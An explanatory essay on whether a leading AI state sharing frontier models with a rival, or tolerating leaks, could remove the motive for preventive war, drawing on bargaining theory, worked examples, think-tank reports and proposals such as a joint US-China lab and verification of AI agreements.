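# Can sharing frontier AI with rival states, or tolerating leaks to them, prevent war?

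## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, American companies build these systems and Chinese companies are some months behind. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The worry is that the gap could grow, because the state ahead in AI (the leader) could use its systems to speed up its own research, weapons design and cyber operations until the state behind (the laggard) can no longer catch up. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position.

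A lagging state that sees this coming still has a working nuclear arsenal, its own AI industry and some ability to hurt the leader. If it expects those assets to lose their value, it may prefer to act before they do, through sabotage, strikes on data centres or open war. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes the risk of an early attack as significant in the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

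One proposed remedy is for the leader to shrink its lead deliberately, either by sharing its AI with the laggard or by accepting that theft, copying and open release will spread it. A laggard that expects to keep up has less to gain from attacking early. The main objection is that the leader also gives up bargaining leverage (what a state can obtain in negotiation because of what it could do if talks failed) and may never get it back. How serious that loss is depends partly on what the laggard receives.

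### Offering AI and tolerating leaks

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability from the leading state to others, whether by gift, sale, publication or theft. A leader that offers AI decides what to transfer and when, and can attach conditions. Leakage is diffusion the leader did not offer, such as theft, unauthorized copying or staff taking know-how elsewhere. A leader tolerates leakage when it could reduce it without giving up too much but chooses not to. A leader that tries hard to stop theft and fails is not tolerating leakage, although its rival may end up with the same files.

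Open release falls between sharing and tolerating leaks. A government that publishes a model offers it to everyone, including rivals. If a private company publishes the model and the government could have forbidden it, the government's policy looks more like toleration.

The forms of transfer differ in how much access the leader can later cut off. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

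| What the laggard gets | What the leader can stop later | What the laggard keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote access to a model | The whole service, at any time | Saved answers, and any models it trained on them |
| Rented compute in a foreign data centre | The whole service, at any time | Models it has already trained there |
| Chips | Further shipments and support | Chips already in its possession |
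| A place in a joint project | Further joint work | Whatever its staff have learned |
| Research findings | Later findings only | The findings |
| Model weights | Later versions only | A working copy, which it can duplicate at will |

The United States has just shown how revocable sharing works. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of compute from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access. Withdrawing access can therefore slow a developer down, but Moonshot would keep every model it has already trained.

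Leakage can take several forms. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. Their American-derived part includes smuggled compute, espionage, returning staff, training environments bought from suppliers, the help Chinese developers get from American models, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. Some of these are ordinary purchases rather than leaks.

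They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and because the United States can do something about it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, which found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The developer Z.AI has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one of The Business Times' sources blames that partly on better American safeguards against distillation. A leader can therefore partly close this channel, so leaving it open is a choice, but it cannot remove abilities that a Chinese model has already acquired.

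### Why states normally settle

It isn't obvious that a coming shift in power should lead to war. In the standard treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know it, there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. An explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from reaching one.

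In the simplest version, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Bargaining Model of War*, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is better than war for both. With even odds and a cost of 0.1 each, A's share could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

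The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both states prefer to war, and it exists whenever war is costly. A stronger state gets a better deal, but an imbalance of power does not give either state a reason to fight.

Fearon finds two convincing ways for the bargain to fail. To get better terms, states may hide their real strength or resolve, and so misjudge each other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they fail to agree because nobody can hold one side to its promise once it has grown stronger. Fearon also considers disputes over things that states cannot divide, but finds this explanation less persuasive. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats those disputes as commitment problems too. Preventive war also comes from a commitment problem, and it may not be rare. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great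 powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### How a coming shift in power defeats the bargain

A rising state has good reason to avoid war while it is still relatively weak, and it will make concessions to do so. Robert Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, explains why those concessions may not be enough. The rising state can hand over everything available today. For the future, it can credibly promise only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. If it promised more, it would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger, and no court or world government would force it to. The declining state fights if today's concessions and the future ones are together worth less to it than a war now.

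In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled Gulf oil would have had considerable leverage over countries that needed the oil. Similarly, a state that is behind in AI could go to war just because it expects permanently worse terms on everything, even if it does not believe that the leader plans to conquer it.

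In Fearon's model, war can follow even when each side knows the other's motives and strength perfectly and neither is intent on conquest. So a leading state cannot solve this particular problem by explaining that it means well. The lagging state may believe the explanation and still expect the leading state to use its stronger position, as states generally do.

In Powell's more general version of the argument, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. The same condition covers surprise attacks, where a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first. It also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. Fearon modelled this last case in 1996, and it bears directly on giving AI away.

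### A worked example

Suppose the laggard would win a war with probability p today and with probability q once the leader has pulled ahead. The two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on, and war reduces the laggard's payoff by c. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. Fighting today is therefore worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the laggard.

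Now let the leader be as generous as it can and concede the whole of today's benefit. After that the laggard expects only the value of fighting later, since a stronger leader will leave it just enough to keep it from going to war. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) − c]. The laggard attacks if fighting today is worth more than waiting, and the comparison simplifies to:

p − δq > (1 − δ)[1 + c(1 − δ)]

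This is Fearon's condition, written using the laggard's odds instead of the rising state's. If δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.5, the stream of benefits is worth 10, fighting today is worth 4, and the laggard attacks if q is below about 0.43. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

At q = 0.3, for instance, waiting is worth only 2.8 to the laggard, so it attacks. Yet both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave the laggard a 45 per cent share. The laggard would get 4.5 and the leader 5.5, whereas war would be worth 4 to each if it also reduced the leader's payoff by 1. But once the laggard's chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, it would accept 20 per cent a period rather than fight, so the leader would have no reason to keep giving it 45 per cent.

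What I'd expect most readers to find surprising is how small a drop is enough: seven percentage points.

The leader can concede only one period's benefit at a time, which is little compared with a long future on worse terms. In the two-round version in MIT OpenCourseWare's slides, which doesn't discount future benefits, war becomes unavoidable only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. That is impossible if the states start out evenly matched.

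The threshold also depends on which side later gets what the two sides save by not fighting. The example gives all the savings to the stronger leader. If the laggard could claim them all instead, and war also cost the leader 1, the laggard would attack only if q fell below about 0.23. Powell's general condition uses this more lenient case, so it identifies the shifts that lead to war however the two sides bargain.

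Raising the cost of war, c, from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41. But at c = 4 the laggard never attacks, however far q falls, because fighting today is worth no more than the single period's benefit that the leader is offering. Waiting gives the laggard at least that much, since it can always decline to fight later. For nuclear-armed states, the high cost of war may matter more than the exact value of q.

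Powell prefers to treat the cost of war as a fraction d of everything at stake, because a fixed cost becomes negligible compared with the benefits over a long enough future. For very patient states, the rising side's chance of winning must then grow by more than d/(1 − d) to cause war. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift must exceed 50 points, which is impossible if the states start evenly matched.

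In his later chapter, Powell doubts whether shifts of the required size are common. A state that sees its position slipping can spend more on arms. It is unclear how far a state that is behind in AI could offset a rival's lead this way.

In these terms, sharing AI or tolerating leaks is an attempt to keep q above the threshold.

### Where the American and Chinese models stand

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

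The nearest comparable figure for 2026 is for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models this way. In the first months of the year, the best open-weight models were about four months, or 8 index points, behind the leading closed models. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. Part of the difference may come from how analysts define the gap. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether analysts compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

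The gap between US and Chinese AI looks much smaller when measured in test scores. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) put it at 2.7 per cent in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, state-owned, 2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Both figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because gaining a few per cent on a test can take a long time.

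The latest reports suggest that the gap may widen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American AI companies clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach up to nine months.

These figures measure model performance, not q. A seven-month lag might not change the odds in a war, or it might change them a great deal if AI progress became fast enough for seven months to decide which side's weapons work.

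## Would a rival go to war to stop an AI lead?

How much sharing AI can reduce the risk of war depends on how likely war would be without it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a lagging state attacks to stop the leader, and sharing halves it. Sharing then makes war one percentage point less likely, and the leader has to weigh that against everything it gives up. If the chance is 30 per cent, halving it makes war 15 percentage points less likely.

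Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely in absolute terms. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation.

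### What raises and lowers the risk

Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version RAND published later. One is the shift in power that a state expects. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country's advantage will last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a laggard may feel it has time to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives one reason to expect delay. AGI would not create geopolitical dominance by itself, according to the report, because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that would fail.

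A rival's decision also depends on whether an attack would work. The worked example in the previous section favours attack by assuming that the winner of a war takes everything for good. Air strikes or cyberattacks on data centres might only delay the laggard's decline. With the same illustrative numbers, and with the leader keeping all the savings from peace, an evenly matched laggard gets 40 per cent of the benefit in each period and a badly weakened one gets 20 per cent. Delaying the decline by one period therefore gains the laggard 0.2, and delaying it by five periods gains about 0.8. If the strike costs 1, as the war did in that example, it has to delay the decline by at least seven periods to be worthwhile. The RAND report recommends spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres, which would make such a long delay harder to achieve.

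Whether a rival attacks also depends on how much it would lose by attacking, including from retaliation. In the worked example, the lagging state did not attack when those losses were large enough, however weak it expected to become.

The remaining variable is how inevitable conflict seems. A state has less reason to attack if it thinks a stronger rival would leave it alone than if it expects an invasion or extreme demands. Fearon's 1995 model can't test whether the stronger state would leave its rival alone, because it assumes that the stronger state always pushes for better terms.

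An attack looks sensible only when several of these conditions hold together. According to a passage of the RAND report that Clark quotes, leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and also think that force can prevent this without setting off a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of that, which helps to explain the low estimate.

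### The leader might be the one that attacks

RAND's later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This complicates the case for sharing. The finding seems plausible because a state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state without it has to act on a forecast.

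Sharing frontier AI addresses the risk that a state that is behind will start a war. It does little about a leader willing to fight to keep its monopoly, because such a leader won't share its models.

Some Americans are already thinking about how to stop a rival by force. CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank's report suggests military strikes for this purpose. The same report advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Any state that is behind has that option, and stealing a model is much less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

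### If AI is worth racing for, is it worth attacking?

The risk of war looks higher if governments accept the most ambitious claims about AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence. That argument depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If both hold, China would also understand what losing the race means, and would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence.

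American statements can add to this fear. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

They give three reasons the rival might not go to war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, although this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely because the project needs so much infrastructure. Or the rival might think it can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader could lose. A leader that shares its AI would be deliberately keeping the race close.

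Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader's nuclear weapons might not deter a limited attack. The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the leader wouldn't risk nuclear war in response. That gamble might look acceptable compared with permanent insecurity. To stop the leader, the rival would have to attack before the AI was finished.

Katzke and Futerman assume the premises of the racing argument without defending them. They make a good case that a government can't consistently believe superintelligence will be decisive and also expect its rivals to do nothing. But their own account suggests that an attack is less likely if the premises are false. If military capabilities improve gradually, they note, other states could probably keep up well enough to maintain rough parity.

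Under the racing assumptions, a promise of good behaviour wouldn't help much. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney points out that a state usually keeps a treaty because it would lose things like trade and military cooperation by breaking it. By definition, other countries could no longer meaningfully punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a laggard might gladly accept a superintelligent rival that could guarantee to share the wealth and leave others alone, but sees no easy way to make such a guarantee credible.

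Delaney thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, mainly because it is hard to disarm a nuclear power reliably. The chance of war is a separate question, because even a country that had fallen behind and expected to be dominated might decide that fighting would be worse.

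### Do people fight because they expect to be weaker later?

The theory makes the demanding assumption that decision-makers will turn down a good offer now because they expect worse ones later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) used a laboratory experiment to test whether people do this. Seventy-two students played in anonymous pairs, 36 in each of two versions of a game. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and the other, the responder, accepted or rejected the offer. If the responder rejected it, both players lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who would control the prize permanently. The proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance from the second round on, so the responder was about to become much weaker.

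The chance that the game would continue after each round was 30 per cent in the short version and 70 per cent in the long one. Fearon's model predicts that responders in the short game will accept a first offer of about 0.73. It predicts that those in the long game will reject every first offer, because too much of the total value lies in the rounds when they will be weak.

In the second run of the experiment, when players had some practice, responders rejected 51 per cent of first-round offers in the short game and 63 per cent in the long one (p = 0.08, one-tailed). When Tingley left out offers below half the prize, which responders almost always rejected, the figures were 45 and 61 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

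The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but far smaller. The model predicts no fighting in the short game, yet responders chose to fight about half the time. Low offers may be part of the reason, since proposers in that game offered an average of only 0.63. The players were also students with a few dollars at stake and no risk of nuclear retaliation. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to a coming loss of bargaining power, but a poor guide to how often governments would go to war over one.

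### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

As long as a state that is behind in AI can destroy some of the leader's cities, the leader can't safely invade it, however good the leader's AI is. Many of the more alarming scenarios therefore require AI to break nuclear deterrence. Fearon argues in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that to do this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarms the other side or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

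A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. If a plan needs a thousand independent steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 37 per cent. AI might make each step more reliable, but without realistic tests the attacker couldn't be confident of how reliable the steps were.

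A near-perfect defence is at least as difficult, and the other side can develop ways to evade it. Fearon lists decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons hidden at sea or in orbit, and small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country beforehand. Concern about American missile defence already appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

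North Korea is probably Fearon's most persuasive example. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States is superior in almost everything else but hasn't persuaded it to stop developing them. If a gap that large gives the United States so little control, faster economic growth from AI may not let it dominate China either.

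Nuclear weapons protect some interests better than others, though. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI in battle might be able to seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear threats are also of limited use in disputes over trade or technical standards. A state that fell behind in AI could therefore lose ground on many issues while keeping its independence. Its government would care about those losses, but probably not enough to risk a nuclear attack on its cities.

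Countermeasures also take time. If AI weakened one side's deterrent faster than that side could adapt, the period before it caught up would be dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A government could therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

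### Would leaders see the danger, and could they remove it?

A government might not act even if the danger were real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to remove the danger, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless.

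Disbelief may not last. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the think tank CNAS notes that he and China's leader discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese policy shows less sign of alarm. CNAS judges that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

Clark concludes from the RAND report that leaders who accept how powerful AI could become are also more likely to consider an attack. This is awkward because telling policymakers about that potential seems obviously right.

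Even a government convinced that it should go to war to stop a rival's AI lead would face practical obstacles. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues don't find all this fully reassuring, because governments have run terrible risks before. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and President Kennedy put the chance that it would happen at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very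 quickly.

The comparison has limits. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could try a naval blockade before attacking. AI progress is harder to see. Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can't easily tell what is running inside it. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND volume, considers this kind of uncertainty the main danger in the years before AGI arrives, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Openness could reduce the risk, though Delaney adds that a government might become more frightened once it knew more.

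In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centres. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign that was not about AI, so the episode is weak evidence about preventive war. But it suggests that a limited strike could target American-owned compute in a third country, which might seem less provocative than hitting it in the United States.

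### What a government would have to believe

Before an attack made sense, the government of a lagging state would have to believe that:

- the leader's AI will soon shift power so far that nuclear weapons no longer protect the laggard's vital interests;
- the leader would exploit that position, whatever it promises now;
- the laggard can't keep up by building, buying or stealing AI;
- an attack would stop the leader or delay it for a long time;
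- the leader would not respond with a war as bad as the future that the laggard is trying to avoid.

If these five were independent and each had even odds of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 3 per cent. But they aren't independent, since a government frightened enough to expect a decisive shift in power will probably also expect the leader to exploit it.

Other beliefs on the list are hard to hold at the same time. The government has to believe that the leader would ruthlessly exploit complete dominance, but wouldn't escalate after losing its most valuable data centres. Timing is also a problem, because early on there is little evidence that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and by the time the evidence is strong, the leader may have copied its models to many sites and improved its defences.

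A surprise attack in peacetime therefore looks unlikely. A crisis over Taiwan is more worrying, because a government that already expects a major war might strike the leader's data centres even if it thought the leader would retaliate. If escalation seems to be coming anyway, even a short delay to the leader's AI might seem worth having. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

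## How could sharing remove the reason to attack, and would parity keep the peace?

A leading state can't make a lagging rival believe in its future generosity just by promising it, but it can change how strong each side will be. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of the capability that frightens its rival, if the coming shift in power leads to wars that both sides would rather avoid.

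### Bargaining over power itself

In most models of preventive war, states bargain over benefits such as territory, while power shifts on its own. In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a territory and, separately, a stock of military resources, and each state's share of those resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. A state that hands over resources today will be weaker tomorrow, so its rival doesn't have to rely on a promise. Chadefaux proves that these states never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

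States have made bargains like this. The United States was building a navy to overtake Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted limits and destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Chadefaux notes that this let Germany's economy grow while making it hard for Germany to turn that growth into a sudden military lead.

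It is hard to tell whether war would have followed without these bargains, and not all of them lasted. Japan also signed the Washington treaty, but renounced it in 1934 and attacked the American fleet in 1941.

Sharing AI differs from scrapping ships because the leader strengthens its rival instead of weakening itself, but the odds in a war depend only on the ratio of the two sides' strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, briefly mentions this option. It includes deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities in its list of ways to avoid a decisive strategic advantage.

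### How much sharing would be enough?

In the earlier worked example, the laggard has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting is worth 4 to it. Suppose its chance will fall to 0.2 if the leader doesn't share its AI. Waiting is then worth only 1.9, even if the leader concedes all of today's benefit, so the laggard attacks. If sharing keeps the chance at 0.45, waiting is worth 4.15, and the laggard no longer has a reason to attack, even if it still expects the leader to drive a hard bargain.

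The leader doesn't have to offer full parity, since a chance of winning above about 0.43 is enough to remove the rival's reason to attack. But if the leader shares so much that its own chance will fall below 0.43, then by the same arithmetic it has a reason to attack first.

| Laggard's later chance of winning | Which state is losing ground | What waiting is worth to that state | Does it attack? |
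| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | The laggard | 1.90 | Yes |
| 0.45 | The laggard | 4.15 | No |
| 0.60 | The leader | 3.70 | Yes |

Peace therefore requires the laggard's chance to be between about 0.43 and 0.57, and a government would have to hit that range without being able to measure that chance. Chadefaux describes a similar problem with capabilities that can only be gained in large steps, such as a first nuclear weapon. A concession may be too small to satisfy the rival, or so large that the state making it becomes the one with something to fear. Sharing model weights is also a large step, although the leader could adjust the number of chips it supplies in smaller ones.

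Sharing also leaves the leader worse off if the laggard would not have attacked. In that case the leader would get 8.1 without sharing, even after conceding all of today's benefit, but only about 6 with it. A war would leave the leader with 4, so on these numbers sharing is worthwhile only if the leader thinks an attack is otherwise more likely than not. But if the leader would lose 100 in a war, ten times everything else at stake, sharing is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds about 2 per cent. The low probability of war in the previous section therefore doesn't settle whether to share, because the answer also depends heavily on how destructive the war would be.

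### Why the theorem may not carry over to AI

Chadefaux's result assumes that military resources have no other use. AI produces wealth as well as power, and he shows that bargaining can fail when the same resource produces both. The rising state must then give up income to reassure its rival, and it may refuse if it cares less about the future than the rival does. Chadefaux suspects that democracies are less patient than autocracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. An American lead over China fits that description fairly well, though he admits that nobody can observe a state's patience directly.

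Copying makes this obstacle smaller, because a leader that hands over a model can still use it to design drugs or write software. But the leader loses the profits and influence that come from being the only supplier.

Other countries complicate the bargain too. In Chadefaux's simplified model with three states, a state that makes a concession to one neighbour becomes weaker against another. If the United States shared its AI with China, it would keep its own copy, so it would be no weaker against a third state such as Russia. But Japan, India and Taiwan would face a better-equipped China, and one of them might become the declining state with a reason to act early.

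Domestic politics can also undermine a deal between rivals. When the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in 1930, many in the army and on the right regarded it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a government that survives such a deal can't guarantee that its successor will keep to it.

### The case for a joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib propose a specific institution for sharing AI. They want both superpowers to obtain transformative AI at the same time, to remove the motive for preventive war.

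Goldstein and Salib don't think disarmament can achieve this. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medical and scientific advances the same systems would have produced. They expect these civilian uses to matter more than the military ones.

Sharing avoids that loss because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. Copying the model costs almost nothing, so a laggard could catch up as soon as the leader allowed it.

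A promise alone wouldn't work, though, because either country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. If nobody has a better model than the joint laboratory's, a country with that model knows it isn't behind.

The laboratory would begin as a merger of a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, and it would pay enough to attract the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and tune American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise one might be able to run 10,000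 times as many copies as the other.

In an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest having both an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits.

The proposal addresses the commitment problem more directly than a promise of restraint does, because it changes what each side could do. Whether it would work depends on demanding practical conditions.

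### Is sharing really free, and is disarmament really hopeless?

Copying a model file is free, but the leader paid to train the model and, by sharing it, gives up the advantage of having it alone. The recipient still needs chips to run it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a way to share a model without releasing its weights. The laggard would run the leader's model in its own territory, on AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. The laggard could use the model privately and the leader couldn't withdraw it, but the laggard couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would suit both sides better than a gift of weights or a remote service that the leader can switch off. Both countries would have to trust the same security hardware, which would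 take years of joint design and inspection.

The chips could in principle also block a new model from running until its owner had shared it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, and that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

Short of disarmament, states could cap the size of training runs or the total compute in data centres, and keep using the models they already have. Aarne and Petrie point out that algorithms would continue to improve under such caps, and that the state with more compute could use more AI systems to improve them. Kreps and colleagues are also pessimistic about limits, and describe traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI.

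NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, raises a more hostile objection. It predicts that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed limits on AI, and compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War arms control. If that prediction is right, a joint laboratory would also be vulnerable, because China could run a secret project alongside it.

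### Could one side hide a better model?

Goldstein and Salib have a reasonable first answer. The most powerful systems will probably need huge, conspicuous data centres. The two countries also only have to be confident that no other project has overtaken the joint laboratory, so they don't have to watch every AI project.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and that only around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could check that many sites. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate comparable amounts of power, so a government might be able to run a site without connecting it to the grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, the same computation would need only about 32 megawatts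 after three years.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle do a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but judges this much harder than other ways to cheat. Those easier ways would still be available. The best chance of catching an underwater project would come during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

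One way to hide a project is to spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of this method makes hidden projects harder to find. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip would still help. Aarne and Petrie work through a related example. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished chip in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. With 5,000 tampered chips, the chance is above 99 per cent, so large-scale cheating is much easier to catch than small-scale cheating.

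*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for verifying limits on research, some of them meant to find secret projects. These are proposals, but a government would have to rely on them for its security.

The joint laboratory could also make hidden AI projects easier. Each country would receive the best base model in the world, and could go on training it in secret or use thousands of copies of it to do AI research. A hidden project would then start with a frontier model, and might need far less compute than Goldstein and Salib assume in their argument about conspicuous data centres. This is probably the most serious problem with the proposal, and it gets worse as AI systems become better researchers.

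The United States would also have to deal with competition at home. In March 2025 Goldstein and Salib counted at least four American companies at the frontier, so merging one of them with DeepSeek would leave at least three outside. To keep the joint laboratory ahead, the government would have to absorb these companies or hold them back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that much of the stock market value of American technology companies depends on their AI prospects, and that no American government would want to cause a crash.

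According to the same paper, a joint project between the United States and its allies could end in gridlock. Two rivals with equal control could block each other even more easily, and a laboratory that can't make decisions will soon lose its lead.

### Equal models don't mean equal power

The tuned versions raise a question of trust, because each country would build its government and perhaps its armed forces around a model that the other country's engineers had helped to train. Aarne and Petrie describe the same worry about security chips, citing the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design components together and justify every choice. Countries might be able to do something similar with a base model, but its behaviour comes from training and is much harder to inspect than a circuit.

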